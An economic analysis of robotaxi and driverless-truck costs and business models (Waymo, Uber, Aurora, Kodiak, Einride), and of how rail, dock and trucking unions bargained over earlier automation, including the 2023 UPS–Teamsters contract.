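When unrest led Waymo to suspend its Los Angeles service in June 2025, its rides in California fell by a third in a month. Uber argues that a platform with human drivers copes better with such interruptions. It says it removed robotaxis from its app in Austin, Atlanta and Dallas during the storms of January 2026 without riders noticing. Replacing robotaxis was easy while they provided few of Uber's rides, but it would be harder if they provided half.

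California barred Waymo from freeways again on 11 November 2026, and Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide, according to Fortune. Fourth-quarter figures should help separate the effect of losing freeways from that of a slow summer.

### What a robotaxi costs to run

Waymo doesn't have to report its costs to the California Public Utilities Commission, so estimates of them rely largely on inference. In its *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, the commission asks companies for mileage, waiting times and passenger numbers, and lets them request that some of the data stay confidential.

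Asplund estimates in *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* that Waymo's annualized revenue was $355 million in February 2026, and that about 63% of revenue remained after the direct cost of providing rides. That implies direct costs of about $131 million a year, or $120 a day for each of the roughly 3,000 cars Waymo then had.

| Cost per car per day | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | $55 | Inferred, from a $100,000 car written off over five years |
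| Remote assistance | $17 | Reported staffing of about 70 people on shift, at an assumed $30 an hour |
| Depots, cleaning, charging, insurance and repairs | $48 | Inferred, as what remains of the $120 |

The $48 looks too low for everything it has to cover, so Asplund's margin may leave out the $55 a day for the vehicle. In that case, the depot and running costs could be $103 a day. The total daily cost per car would then be about $175, still well below the $324 in revenue implied by the same estimates. Waymo's rides probably cover their direct costs, which don't include developing the software or expanding to new cities.

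In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California averaged about 170 miles a day. At that distance, $120 to $175 a day is $0.71 to $1.03 per mile driven.

### The thresholds for each account

Tunca's threshold for platforms to lose their advantage is half the ride-hailing fare, or about $1.63 a mile at Quartz's median fare of $3.25. To meet it, a robotaxi would have to cost less than 85 cents per mile driven if 47.9% of its miles are empty, or 96 cents if 41.1% are. Estimates for Waymo fall on both sides of these limits, so it may be much closer to the threshold than Tunca's timeline of five to ten years suggests.

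If 47.9% of its miles are driven without a passenger, a robotaxi that costs more than $1.69 per mile driven would lose money at today's fares. The platforms' case would be secure if costs were that high, but Waymo's direct costs are probably well below $1.69. A robotaxi that costs between 85 cents and $1.69 per mile can make money at today's fares but is vulnerable to a price war.

Whether Waymo needs Uber also depends on how busy the cars are. Khosrowshahi said in August 2026 that robotaxis on Uber often complete a number of daily trips in the mid-20s to low 30s. Waymo's cars in California completed about 24 a day in September. If a car could get 30 rides a day through Uber or 24 through its owner's app, at the same fare, the owner would make more from Uber only if Uber kept less than 20% of the fare. The limit would be somewhat lower after counting the running costs of the extra rides.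 If the owner's app reached 28 rides, the limit would fall to about 7%, too little to support Uber's present business.

Covering the busiest hours is harder for an integrated firm. Uber reports that demand in Austin on a typical Monday is about 45% of Saturday's, and that demand at the quietest times of day is about 5% of the weekly peak. At Uber's average San Francisco fare of $17.47, a car that costs $145 a day needs between eight and nine rides a day to cover that cost. At half that fare, it needs 17. An integrated firm can therefore afford to keep some cars mainly for busy periods while fares stay high, but a price war would make human drivers cheaper for covering the peaks.

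## Who will own driverless trucks and the freight customers

Waymo owns its cars and is moving its riders to its own app. Aurora also owns the driverless trucks it runs today, but from 2027 it wants carriers to buy the trucks, keep their freight customers and pay Aurora by the mile for the driving. How well that would protect the carriers depends on which of their assets a newcomer would struggle to copy.

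### What carriers own and what a newcomer can rent

A full-truckload carrier needs trucks, trailers, parking and shippers with loads, but few terminals, so entering the business is cheap. Someone with a single truck can get loads from a broker, a firm that finds trucks for shippers and keeps a margin. The large carriers' main advantage is that they have contracts with big shippers and enough trucks to honour them.

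Less-than-truckload and parcel carriers are much harder to copy. Three pallets going from Dallas to Cleveland pass through at least two terminals. A local driver collects them along with other customers' goods, terminal workers sort everything by destination, a second driver takes a full trailer to a terminal near Cleveland, and a third makes the delivery. A carrier with terminals in 100 cities can connect 4,950 pairs of cities, while a newcomer with terminals in ten can connect only 45 and still has to fill the trailers. After Yellow, one of the largest less-than-truckload carriers, collapsed in 2023, it sold 130 terminals for nearly $1.9 billion, mostly to its rivals.

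A newcomer to full-truckload work can rent most of what it needs. In Aurora's *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Chris Urmson called trucking a "plug-and-play" market because truck stops and repair networks already exist, whereas robotaxis need new depots. Aurora is testing a system in which its truck drives itself to the pump and truck-stop staff fill the tank. Roush, a vehicle engineering company, fits Aurora's equipment to trucks made by International. Brokers can supply the loads, and one broker, Uber Freight, is already an Aurora customer.

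A newcomer needs years to build a driving system and a safety record. It also has to work out with each shipper how a truck with nobody on board gets through the gate, finds the right dock and hands over the paperwork. Aurora expected most of its 2026 revenue to come from trips between customers' own sites (*First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter*, 2026), so it is already learning to make these arrangements, which gives it some of the knowledge it would need to deal with shippers directly.

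### Two dollars a mile or 85 cents

Under Aurora's present model, Transportation as a Service, Aurora owns and insures the trucks and holds the federal authority to operate them. According to MarketBeat, Urmson described this as operating like a trucking company, but "under the flag of our partners". Under the planned model, Driver as a Service, the carrier would buy the truck and subscribe to the driving system.

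*Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, gives Aurora's revenue targets as more than $2.00 a mile for the first model and more than $0.85 for the second. Aurora forecasts that 200 trucks will bring in about $80 million a year, or $400,000 each. This is consistent with the higher target, since a truck driving 200,000 miles a year at $2.00 a mile would earn $400,000.

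| | Aurora hauls the freight | The carrier subscribes |
|---|---|---|
| Who buys the truck | Aurora | The carrier |
| Insurance | Aurora | Split, with Aurora covering the driving system |
| Aurora's target per mile | Above $2.00 | Above $0.85 |
| Aurora's revenue per truck at 225,000 miles a year | $450,000 | $191,000 |

The $1.15 difference has to pay for everything except the driving. If a truck and trailer with Aurora's equipment cost $200,000 and lasted a million miles, the distance Aurora designed its newest equipment to last, they would cost 20 cents a mile. Fuel at $4 a gallon and seven miles to the gallon would add 57 cents, and repairs and tyres might add 20. That would leave only 18 cents for insurance, interest, yards, dispatchers and profit. If the $2.00 applies only to loaded miles, one empty mile for every nine loaded ones would use up 11 of those cents.

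Aurora therefore earns more revenue but little extra profit by hauling freight itself. If its driving system costs 40 cents a mile to run and the last 18 cents all go to insurance and other overheads, Aurora makes 45 cents a mile in both models. That is 53% of an 85-cent fee but less than 23% of $2.00 in freight revenue. Aurora told investors that it expects a lower margin on the trucks it runs itself.

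Money to buy trucks is the bigger constraint. At $200,000 each, 10,000 trucks would cost $2 billion. Aurora had nearly $1.2 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026 and expected to use about $200 million a quarter. It also needs a large fleet to cover its costs. Research and overheads, excluding pay in shares, came to $201 million in the second quarter, or about $800 million a year. Even if the whole 85 cents a mile were profit, Aurora would need about 4,200 trucks, each driving 225,000 miles a year, to cover that. At 45 cents a mile, it would need about 7,900. It can reach that size much sooner if carriers buy the trucks.

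The change will be gradual. Aurora calls 2027 a transition year in which customers will switch one at a time, and finance chief David Maday said the company could support up to 500 trucks of its own if necessary. In October, FleetOwner reported that Aurora expected 2027 revenue to be 150% higher than late in 2026. If that means growth from an annual rate of $80 million to $200 million, Aurora could get the extra $120 million from about 630 subscribed trucks working all year, or from 300 more trucks of its own. Those 300 would bring its own fleet to the 500 Maday said it could support, so strong revenue growth in 2027 wouldn't by itself show that carriers had started buying trucks.

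### Why a carrier would buy

Aurora's fee of 85 cents a mile is only a little below the cost of a human driver, which Maday put at roughly $1.00 a mile, according to Yahoo Finance's *Aurora Innovation Touts 250K Incident-Free Driverless Miles, Targets 200+ Trucks in 2026*. Most of the sales pitch is about using each truck more. Maday said a driverless truck could cover more than 250,000 miles a year, against 100,000 to 125,000 with a human driver.

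FreightWaves reported Aurora's estimate that, on the 1,000-mile route between Fort Worth and Phoenix, a lone driver completes three trips a week and a driverless truck eight. At the $2.05 a mile that Aurora assumed, weekly revenue per truck rises from $6,150 to $16,400. But eight trips a week leave 21 hours for each trip, and the driving alone takes nearly 17 hours at 60 miles an hour. Fuelling, inspection, changing trailers and waiting for the next load would have to fit into the other four.

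The driverless trucks working for the carrier Werner each averaged more than 4,000 miles a week in early 2026, which Aurora converts to over 225,000 miles a year. That is about twice what a human driver covers but only half of what the Phoenix example requires. The figure also comes from a small fleet that got a lot of attention.

The $2.05 rate helps explain why carriers want to own the trucks. A carrier that gets $2.05 from a shipper and pays Aurora $2.00 to haul the load keeps five cents. Aurora is then like a small trucking company that takes loads from a larger one. Freight rates may have risen since Aurora chose that figure in 2025, but the carrier would still give up most of the revenue. Urmson said customers "want to own these assets".

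### Hirschbach's 500 trucks

The first large test is an agreement between Aurora and Hirschbach Motor Lines, a carrier that already pays Aurora to haul some of its loads. In a memorandum announced in April 2026, Hirschbach said it intended to own and operate 500 trucks with Aurora's system, to be delivered in 2027 and 2028.

At 225,000 miles a year and 85 cents a mile, Aurora would receive about $96 million a year from 500 trucks, which is consistent with its description of the deal as worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. The trucks would cover as many miles as about 1,000 human drivers. Hirschbach's chief executive, Richard Stocking, said the trucks would take the longer and less desirable routes and give the company's drivers more flexibility.

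Aurora describes its memorandum with Hirschbach as non-binding and warns investors that it may not lead to orders. In May, the company expected to sign a final contract later in the year. Urmson said the terms would be the framework for Aurora's other partnerships. Executives have also spoken of customer interest in "thousands of trucks", according to MarketBeat, but such interest is weaker evidence of future orders than the memorandum.

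### Volvo, Kodiak and Einride

Volvo, a truck maker, acts as an intermediary between Aurora and shippers. Its division Volvo Autonomous Solutions sells freight transport using Volvo trucks and Aurora's driving system. Customers include DSV, a Danish logistics company, and AVI-SPL, which installs audio-visual equipment. Volvo plans to start running without drivers in early 2027 and to have more than 300 driverless trucks by the end of that year. Aurora treats Volvo as a subscriber, much as it treats a carrier.

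Volvo projects $3 billion in revenue from autonomous vehicles within five years. If all of that came from freight at $400,000 a truck, Volvo would need 7,500 trucks. A business of that size would compete with the carriers that buy Volvo's ordinary trucks, so Volvo has good reason to be careful about how many shippers it serves directly.

Truck makers also have some power over the software companies. Aurora kept a person in its cabs until July 2026 because Paccar, which makes its Peterbilt trucks, had asked for an observer. Aurora no longer needed the observer once it switched to International's trucks, which it could do because it had designed its system to work on several makes of truck. It is now retiring the Peterbilts.

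Kodiak's driverless trucks in the Permian Basin belong to its customer Atlas Energy Solutions, which mines sand and delivers it to oil wells. Atlas received its first two in January 2025 as part of an order for 100, and it pays Kodiak for the driving. Because Atlas hauls the sand it sells, there is no separate carrier to bypass.

Einride, a Swedish company, is closest to Waymo's model. It sells transport directly to shippers and develops its own driverless trucks, though most of the electric trucks it runs still have human drivers. Einride (2026) reported contracted annual recurring revenue of $167 million in November 2026, up from $95 million at the end of June. Such figures usually include contracts for services that haven't started yet. The growth is good evidence that shippers will deal with a newcomer, but we can't infer much from it about whether driverless trucks make money.

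| | Owns or supplies the truck | Supplies the driving system | Deals with the shipper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora today | Aurora | Aurora | Mostly the partner carrier |
| Aurora and Hirschbach, planned | Hirschbach | Aurora | Hirschbach |
| Volvo | Volvo | Aurora | Volvo |
| Kodiak in the Permian Basin | Atlas | Kodiak | Atlas |
| Einride | Einride | Einride | Einride |

### What on-board computers did to owner-operators

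An earlier technology, the on-board computer, changed who owned trucks in the United States. In the late 1980s, carriers began installing these computers, which recorded how a truck was driven, including its speed and how long its engine idled. The economists George Baker and Thomas Hubbard studied the effect in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004), using federal truck surveys from 1987 and 1992.

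Their theory starts from the fact that a company can't watch a driver who is 500 miles away. An employee may speed in order to take a longer break, which wastes fuel and wears out the company's truck. Drivers who own their trucks pay for the fuel and wear themselves, so they drive more carefully. But ownership also gives them a reason to spend time looking for better-paid loads and bargaining with the company. Once a computer records the driving, the company can reward careful employees and no longer needs drivers to own the trucks.

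The results fit the theory. Driver ownership fell more in the kinds of haulage where computers spread faster, especially on long trips, where careless driving costs the most. Employees whose trucks had the computers also drove better than those without them. Some carriers may have installed computers because they already planned to use more employees, so the computers may not have caused the whole shift.

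A driverless truck takes this much further. The software drives the same way whoever owns the truck, so ownership is no longer needed to encourage careful driving. Who should own the truck then depends on other advantages, such as cheap credit, enough freight to keep it moving day and night, and staff to inspect it between trips, all of which favor large carriers.

In a companion paper, *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (2003), Baker and Hubbard studied whether shippers used their own trucks or hired a carrier. Computers that only monitored drivers led more shippers to run their own fleets. Those that also helped dispatchers locate and redirect trucks favoured carriers, which have more customers and so can find another load nearby. Driverless trucks could have both effects. A shipper such as Walmart would no longer have to manage drivers, but a truck that can work 20 hours a day is worth most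 to a company that always has another load for it.

The outlook for owner-operators is poor on long highway routes. They earn money both by driving and by owning a truck, and driverless trucks would eliminate the income from driving. In the earlier example, the truck's owner had 18 cents a mile left for insurance, interest and other expenses. If those came to 13 cents, the owner would keep five cents a mile, or about $11,000 a year per truck. An owner would need six trucks, costing $1.2 million, to make $67,500.

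Owner-operators and small carriers could also lose work before any employee does. Aurora's trucks now do a job that large carriers often give to subcontractors, and a carrier can stop using subcontractors without laying anyone off.

But owner-operators have survived better monitoring before. Federal rules have required electronic logs in most long-haul trucks since 2017, and self-employed drivers still hold about 7% of heavy-truck jobs. They can keep the work that driverless trucks don't do, such as securing heavy equipment, serving small sites and driving routes outside the Sun Belt. More of them would compete for that work, though, which would probably lower rates.

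### Who keeps the saving

Carriers could keep their customers and still make little from driverless trucks. Suppose a carrier has $30,000 a year in costs for each truck that don't depend on mileage. Doubling the miles from 112,500 to 225,000 cuts these costs from 27 cents a mile to 13. The carrier also saves the $1.00 a mile it spends on a driver, for a total saving of about $1.13 a mile. Aurora takes 85 cents of that, or three-quarters, and the carrier keeps 28 cents, or $63,000 a year per truck. That is a good return for the first carriers to buy the trucks.

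Full-truckload carriers probably won't keep the 28 cents for long, because they compete hard on price. Once several of them subscribe on similar terms, shippers can demand lower rates, and the 28 cents goes to shippers. While freight rates still reflect the cost of human drivers, a carrier can reject a fee above $1.13 and keep hiring drivers. After rates fall, it can't make money with human drivers on those routes, so only another supplier can protect it from a higher fee. Urmson predicts that within five years carriers without Aurora's system "just won't be competitive in long haul".

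The number of suppliers therefore matters more to carriers than who owns the trucks. Development costs favour having few suppliers, since $800 million a year works out to 71 cents a mile for a supplier with 5,000 trucks but only 7 cents for one with 50,000. The market looks large enough for several suppliers with 50,000 trucks each. Aurora estimates that its trucks could serve routes with 60 billion miles of truck traffic a year by 2028, and 50,000 trucks would cover about 11 billion. Kodiak and Waabi already compete with Aurora, and Insider Monkey's *PlusAI Picked a SPAC to Fund Its 2027 Autonomous-Truck Launch* (2026) describes another developer's plan to start commercial service in 2027. Several of these companies could still run out of money before they reach that size.

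Carriers also get regular chances to switch suppliers, because equipment that lasts a million miles wears out in about four and a half years at 225,000 miles a year. A large carrier that replaces some of its trucks every year could buy from two suppliers and move its orders towards the cheaper one. A carrier with five trucks has much less bargaining power. A supplier that signed exclusive deals with the main truck makers would be harder to leave, but that hasn't happened yet, since Volvo has agreements with both Aurora and Waabi.

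A supplier could also sell directly to shippers, as Waymo is doing with riders. Large shippers compare bids from many carriers, so winning them over may take less marketing than persuading millions of people to install an app. Urmson said Aurora saw no need to do this and would rather help carriers such as Werner and Schneider grow, though Aurora has a reason to say so while it needs their money to buy trucks. However, large shippers also send freight to small towns and snowy states, and a carrier with both driverless and human-driven trucks can take all of it. Until driverless trucks can serve most of a shipper's routes, full-truckload carriers will probably keep the customers, while suppliers and shippers get most of the gain.

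Less-than-truckload and parcel carriers are in a stronger position. Their terminals already work as transfer hubs, so they can automate the trips between terminals without adding a detour or an extra trailer swap. A supplier that wanted to take their customers would have to build a terminal network first. These carriers also have fewer rivals able to undercut them, so they should be able to keep more of the saving. FedEx is already one of Aurora's customers.

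## How transport unions bargained over earlier automation

Many drivers at less-than-truckload and parcel carriers belong to a union. Whether they get a share of the savings from driverless trucks depends largely on how much money they could cost an employer that refused to share them. Railway and dock unions have bargained over labour-saving machines and won severance pay, guaranteed wages and years of delay in introducing the machines. The Teamsters, the truckers' union, lost most of its freight members before any machine could replace them.

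### What gives a transport union leverage

A transport strike is costly at once because train journeys and the unloading of ships cannot be stockpiled, whereas a car maker can sell from stock during a strike. When dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts stopped work for three days in October 2024, shipping prices surged and cargo backed up at 36 ports, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell (2025). A union also needs replacement workers to be scarce, or the employer will carry on without its members. And it needs rival firms to pay similar wages, or an employer that agrees to its terms will lose customers.

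Each of these advantages can disappear. Shippers can switch to another carrier or another kind of transport, and the government may forbid a strike that would do too much damage. When a machine removes the need for skill in a job, employers can find replacement workers more easily, and a driverless truck needs no driver.

Cheaper rivals are the hardest problem for a union, because it can't strike against a company where it has no members. Rose's *An Economic Assessment of Surface Freight Transportation Deregulation* (1988) put labour at 60% of truckers' operating costs and non-union wages at 25 to 35% below union wages. On those figures, a non-union carrier's total costs would be 15 to 21% lower than a union carrier's.

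### Firemen on diesel locomotives

On a steam locomotive, a fireman tended the boiler while the engineer drove. Diesel locomotives have no boiler, but a 1950 national agreement kept firemen on many of them. On 2 November 1959, the major American railways demanded a complete revision of train crews' pay and work rules. The five unions involved replied in September 1960 with demands for higher pay and job security, according to the National Mediation Board (1964), the federal agency for railway labour disputes.

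The unions had leverage because they had members on nearly every large railway, so a strike could have stopped freight across the country. But in August 1963, Congress banned a strike for 180 days and sent the two hardest issues, firemen and the size of train crews, to binding arbitration. Congress had never imposed arbitration by law before, according to Emergency Board No. 177 (1970), a panel the president later appointed to look into the same dispute.

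The arbitrators issued their award in November 1963. They rejected the charge that firemen were paid to do nothing, but found that freight trains seldom needed them because a brakeman usually rode in the cab too. Each railway could list the freight and yard crews it thought didn't need a fireman, and the union could keep firemen on up to 10% of those crews. The railway could eliminate the fireman's job on the rest. Firemen would get severance pay or continued employment, depending on their length of service. The Harvard Crimson (1963) reported that only 3,500 of 40,000 firemen would be dismissed, and that most would stay until they retired, quit, died or got a comparable railway job.

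The railways eliminated 18,000 firemen's jobs under the award and saved more than $1 billion in six years. They estimated that restoring the jobs would have cost $233 million in 1969. Even at that rate, saving $1 billion would take more than four years, so most of the jobs must have gone early in the period. Ordinary retirements and resignations could hardly have removed so many firemen so quickly. Severance and transfers probably accounted for much of the reduction, and Emergency Board No. 177 noted that some firemen had ended up in less desirable jobs.

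Engineers got part of the saving. In July 1964, their union won an extra $1.50 a day for those who worked without a fireman.

The award lasted only two years, and the firemen's union tried to get the jobs back. In July 1970 its successor, the United Transportation Union, struck three railways, and the president declared an emergency the same day. Emergency Board No. 177 recommended that the railways hire no more firemen, keep the roughly 20,000 still employed until they left, and combine the work with the brakeman's job.

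The two sides settled in July 1972, nearly 13 years after the railways' first demand. Under the training agreement described by the United Transportation Union, railways had to train firemen and promote them to engineer, so the fireman's job changed from a lifetime occupation to a form of apprenticeship.

### The West Coast dockworkers' bargain of 1960

West Coast dockworkers gave up their work rules in exchange for payment rather than wait to lose them. The rules limited how much cargo a crane could lift at once, fixed the number of workers in a gang, and made dockworkers handle the same cargo more than once. They preserved work but stopped employers from making full use of forklifts, pallets and, later, containers.

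The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) had one contract for the whole Pacific coast, so a shipping company couldn't escape it by using another American port there. A strike would also have left expensive ships idle. The employers, represented by the Pacific Maritime Association, therefore had good reason to pay for the union's cooperation.

The two sides reached their agreement in October 1960, and its text appears in ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960). The agreement let employers change working methods, use labour-saving machines and stop hiring unnecessary workers, as long as they didn't overload individuals or make the work unsafe. A basic gang for loose cargo still had to include at least four people in the ship's hold, plus others to run the winch, watch the hatch and attach the loads.

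In return, the employers promised $5 million a year for five and a half years. Together with $1.5 million they had already set aside, this created a fund of $29 million. The fund paid for early retirement and other benefits, and it guaranteed a minimum number of paid hours if the new methods reduced work. The guarantee didn't cover work lost to a fall in trade, and the benefits would shrink if the money ran short. A strike against the agreement could cost the fund up to $13,650 a day.

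Only fully registered dockworkers qualified. The union was therefore trading away jobs that would mostly have gone to people it didn't yet represent, which made the bargain easier for its members to accept.

By 1979 membership had fallen, but nobody had been laid off and earnings had risen, according to a book by Lincoln Fairley quoted in Air Freight News. Fairley had been the union's research director, so his favourable verdict isn't neutral. He acknowledged a temporary setback. In July 1971, 15,000 dockworkers began the first coastwide strike in 23 years, partly to win stronger pay guarantees and a clearer claim to disputed work.

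The union is still strong enough to win high pay. Full-time registered workers earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights*. But it has less control over machines than it did in 1960. Later contracts allowed employers to automate terminals, and several projects have gone ahead since 2008. The union had little success in offsetting those concessions in the 2023 negotiations, according to S&P Global, though it did secure a set number of mechanics at automated terminals.

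### The East Coast contract of 2025

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, has tried to limit automation itself. It worried most about semi-automated cranes, which need fewer operators. Port operators replied that American ports were falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore.

About 45,000 workers joined the strike of October 2024. They returned after three days with a 62% pay rise over six years, which would lift the top hourly rate from $39 to $63. The rise depended on an agreement about automation by 15 January, but talks broke down in November. In December Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly supported the union and said the savings from automation were nowhere near the harm it caused workers, according to Transport Topics' *Port Strike Averted as Dockworkers Ratify New Contract*.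 The railway unions, by contrast, had faced a government determined to prevent a strike.

The two sides reached a deal a week before the deadline. A source quoted by Fortune (2025) said it gave ports more freedom to introduce new technology but required them to hire workers when they did, and ruled out full automation. Nearly 99% of the members who voted approved the contract, which runs until 30 September 2030, according to the International Longshoremen's Association (2025). It covers 24,000 container workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*.

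The contract is too recent for a useful comparison of headcounts. It could preserve jobs even if each container takes less labor to handle. If a port installs cranes that need half as many operators per container and handles twice as many containers, employment stays the same. If trade is flat, the hiring requirement removes much of the saving from the cranes, so employers will have a strong reason to challenge it in 2030.

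### How the Teamsters lost their leverage

The Teamsters once had as much power over trucking as the ILWU had over the docks. In the 1950s they represented about 90% of long-haul drivers, according to Phenomenal World's *The Window of Opportunity in Trucking* (2026). Their leader, Jimmy Hoffa, had drivers at union companies refuse to deliver goods to a non-union freight yard until its workers joined. In 1964 Hoffa won the National Master Freight Agreement, which set pay and conditions for 450,000 truckers at 16,000 companies, according to The Real News.

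Federal regulation protected that power. The Interstate Commerce Commission usually refused to license a new carrier that would hurt existing ones, and it let carriers set rates together. A unionized carrier could raise pay and pass on the cost, because its rivals had the same contract and newcomers couldn't get in. Licenses became so valuable that their average price was $500,000 in the mid-1970s, but by 1982 it had fallen to $15,000.

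The commission began to relax the rules in the late 1970s, and Congress confirmed the change in the Motor Carrier Act of 1980. The number of interstate trucking companies grew from 16,000 in 1975 to more than 33,000 in 1985. Most of the newcomers hauled full truckloads and hired non-union drivers.

Some union companies also set up non-union businesses. Consolidated Freightways started one that is now part of XPO, and others closed and then reopened across town under a new name with a non-union crew, according to Land Line's *The last legacy LTL standing*.

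Rose (1987), in *Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation*, measured how trucking deregulation affected the union wage premium, the percentage by which union members' pay exceeds that of similar non-union workers. She used the Current Population Survey, a government household survey, to compare union and non-union drivers' wages before and after deregulation, adjusting for differences in the workers' characteristics. She also looked at union contracts and drivers outside the regulated industry.

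| | Before deregulation | After deregulation |
|---|---|---|
| Union wage premium | 50% | 27% |
| Union pay if a non-union driver earned $10.00 before | $15.00 | $12.00 |
| Non-union pay implied by the premium | $10.00 | $9.45 |

The second row uses Rose's estimate that union drivers' real wages fell by 20% between 1973–75 and 1983–85. Non-union pay would then have fallen by only about 5 or 6%. The recession of the early 1980s hurt both groups, so it can't easily explain why union drivers lost so much more. Rose put union drivers' combined losses at $950 million to $1.6 billion a year. She concluded that they had been getting more than two-thirds of the industry's rents, the extra income it earned from being protected against competition.

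Part of the premium may have reflected better drivers. In *Trucking Deregulation and Labor Earnings*, Hirsch (1993) found a much smaller premium when he followed the same people over time. Michael Belzer, who studied the industry for a labour-backed think tank, noted in *Paying the Toll* (1994) that real wages fell in many industries in those years. Both points give good reason to doubt that regulation explained the whole 50%, but they don't explain why the premium fell so sharply when regulation ended.

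Lower pay didn't save the union jobs. A union driver who earned 50% more than a non-union driver would have had to give up a third of their wages to match non-union pay. After a 20% cut, union drivers were still much more expensive than non-union drivers. Hirsch (1988) concluded that only far larger concessions could have prevented the fall in membership.

*Compensation, unionization, and deregulation in the motor carrier industry*, a study of carriers rather than drivers, found that average pay barely fell at the union companies that survived. But many union companies left the industry. The union could therefore protect pay where it still had members, even as its membership shrank.

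| Year | Teamsters covered by freight agreements | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 450,000 | The Real News |
| 1985 | 150,000 to 160,000, including 40,000 to 50,000 laid off | Belzer |
| 1994 | About 150,000 | Belzer |
| 2013 | About 40,000, with no national agreement | Teamsters for a Democratic Union |

The last figure comes from *Teamster Future in Trucking* (2013), published by Teamsters for a Democratic Union, a reform group within the union. The counts aren't strictly comparable, and union coverage was already falling in the 1970s as freight moved to cheaper carriers. But deregulation clearly made the decline much faster. *Union Wage Premiums Following Intrastate Deregulation* (Trick and Peoples, 2010) cites figures showing that the unionized share of drivers at for-hire carriers fell from 55.8% just before deregulation to 24.9% by 1995.

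When the Teamsters struck the remaining national carriers in 1994, the Los Angeles Times wrote that "the public hardly noticed". Yellow's bankruptcy in 2023 eliminated another 22,000 Teamster jobs, according to FreightWaves' *Why Teamsters allowed 22,000 union jobs to vanish*. Two large union less-than-truckload carriers remain, ABF Freight and TForce Freight, and TForce's agreement covers only about 8,000 workers (Teamsters, 2024).

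The union remained strong longest in the parts of trucking where a new firm needed a network of terminals. In 1991, it represented workers at almost 70% of the largest less-than-truckload carriers, which rely on such networks, but at only 24% of the largest full-truckload carriers.

### Selling jobs, buying time and being bypassed

Unions could get paid for giving up jobs when employers needed their consent and couldn't get the work done elsewhere. The West Coast employers all contributed to the same fund, so none of them gained an advantage by refusing to pay. The $5 million a year they paid was modest, at about $330 for each of 15,000 dockworkers, the number who struck in 1971. But the guarantee was worth more than that to members because it protected them if machines spread faster than expected.

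The firemen's union could have bargained over much larger savings. Running without the 18,000 firemen was worth $233 million a year to the railways by 1969, so they could probably have afforded a generous settlement. The union tried to keep the jobs rather than trade them for a settlement, and the arbitrators let the railways eliminate most of them in exchange for severance pay and job protection. In 1970 the two sides were still arguing over how to share the savings from phasing out the remaining firemen.

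Delay still helps workers who are close to retirement. A railroad fireman who was 55 in 1959 could have retired before the dispute ended, and an older East Coast dockworker may need protection only until 2030. Delay helps a 30-year-old much less, unless the union uses the time to negotiate pay guarantees or retraining.

In most of trucking, the Teamsters could neither sell their consent to changes nor delay them, because new companies could hire non-union drivers without asking the union. Railway unions faced few new competitors of this kind after deregulation. Rose found that railway workers' real hourly earnings rose by 20% between 1975 and 1985, even as the railways cut jobs.

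The difference also affected who bore the losses. The dock agreements protected existing members, so the people who lost out were mainly those who would otherwise have joined the industry later. In trucking, existing members lost pay, and many lost their jobs when their companies closed. Full-truckload carriers are still mostly non-union, so few of them would need a union's consent to buy driverless trucks.

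## What unions can do about driverless vehicles now

Few of the truck drivers most exposed to automation belong to a union. Recent household surveys put membership among American truck drivers at roughly one in ten, and most members work for parcel and less-than-truckload carriers. UPS had 340,000 unionised workers in 2023, though many sort parcels rather than drive (Hadero, 2023, *UPS reaches deal with 340,000-person union, averting potentially disastrous strike*).

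Of the 294,000 long-haul jobs that Viscelli considered exposed, 211,000 are at full-truckload carriers, where unions are rare. Even if every driver in the other 83,000 jobs belonged to a union, unions would cover 28% of the total. The true share must be much lower, because drivers at FedEx and most large less-than-truckload carriers have no union.

### The UPS contract

The UPS drivers' contract directly addresses driverless vehicles, but accounts of its strength differ. The union told members that new language prevents UPS from introducing drones, driverless vehicles or platooning during the contract without bargaining (Teamsters, 2023). UPS must also meet the union at least 45 days before any proposed change in technology.

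The wording that Supply Chain Dive quoted from the tentative agreement looks weaker. It requires UPS to give six months' notice of drones, platooning or driverless pickup and delivery vehicles, and then to "bargain the effects of any such change". If UPS had to bargain over the decision itself, it would have to negotiate before buying the trucks. Under this wording, it can decide to buy them and then negotiate severance, transfers and retraining, so the union can claim compensation but cannot veto the purchase. It is also unclear whether "pickup and delivery vehicles" include the trucks that run between UPS terminals, which are much easier to automate than delivery vans.

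The Teamsters' contract with UPS, the *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023), runs until 31 July 2028. The union will have the most leverage then, because it can threaten to strike over the next contract. Driverless trucks don't sort parcels or carry them to the door, so a strike could stop UPS even if it had automated every trip between terminals. The long-haul drivers' bargaining power therefore comes largely from colleagues whose work is harder to automate.

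UPS would also have more savings to share than most carriers. Its chief executive said in 2023 that full-time drivers would average about $170,000 a year in pay and benefits by the end of the contract. For a driver who covers 112,500 miles a year, that is $1.51 a mile. Replacing that driver with Aurora's system at 85 cents a mile would save about $74,000 a year, compared with $17,000 at a carrier whose drivers cost $1.00 a mile. If UPS gave the displaced driver half the savings for five years, the payments would total about $186,000.

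The same calculation gives UPS a strong reason to automate, and FedEx, which is already Aurora's customer, can automate without asking a union. If FedEx cut its costs this way and UPS couldn't, UPS would lose parcels and the Teamsters would lose jobs anyway. The union can probably win a good settlement in 2028, but not a permanent ban on driverless vehicles.

The Teamsters already have some control over how UPS cuts its workforce. In April 2026, UPS settled a dispute with the union by agreeing to limit a buyout programme to 7,500 drivers and to offer no further severance programme before the contract expires, according to Bloomberg Law's *UPS Agrees to Cap Driver Buyout Offers in Teamsters Settlement* (2026). Long-haul drivers were eligible, and seniority decided who got an offer. The cap makes it harder for UPS to shrink the union's membership by paying drivers to leave, but it also denies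 buyouts to some drivers who might have wanted them.

### Bargaining rights for ride-hail drivers

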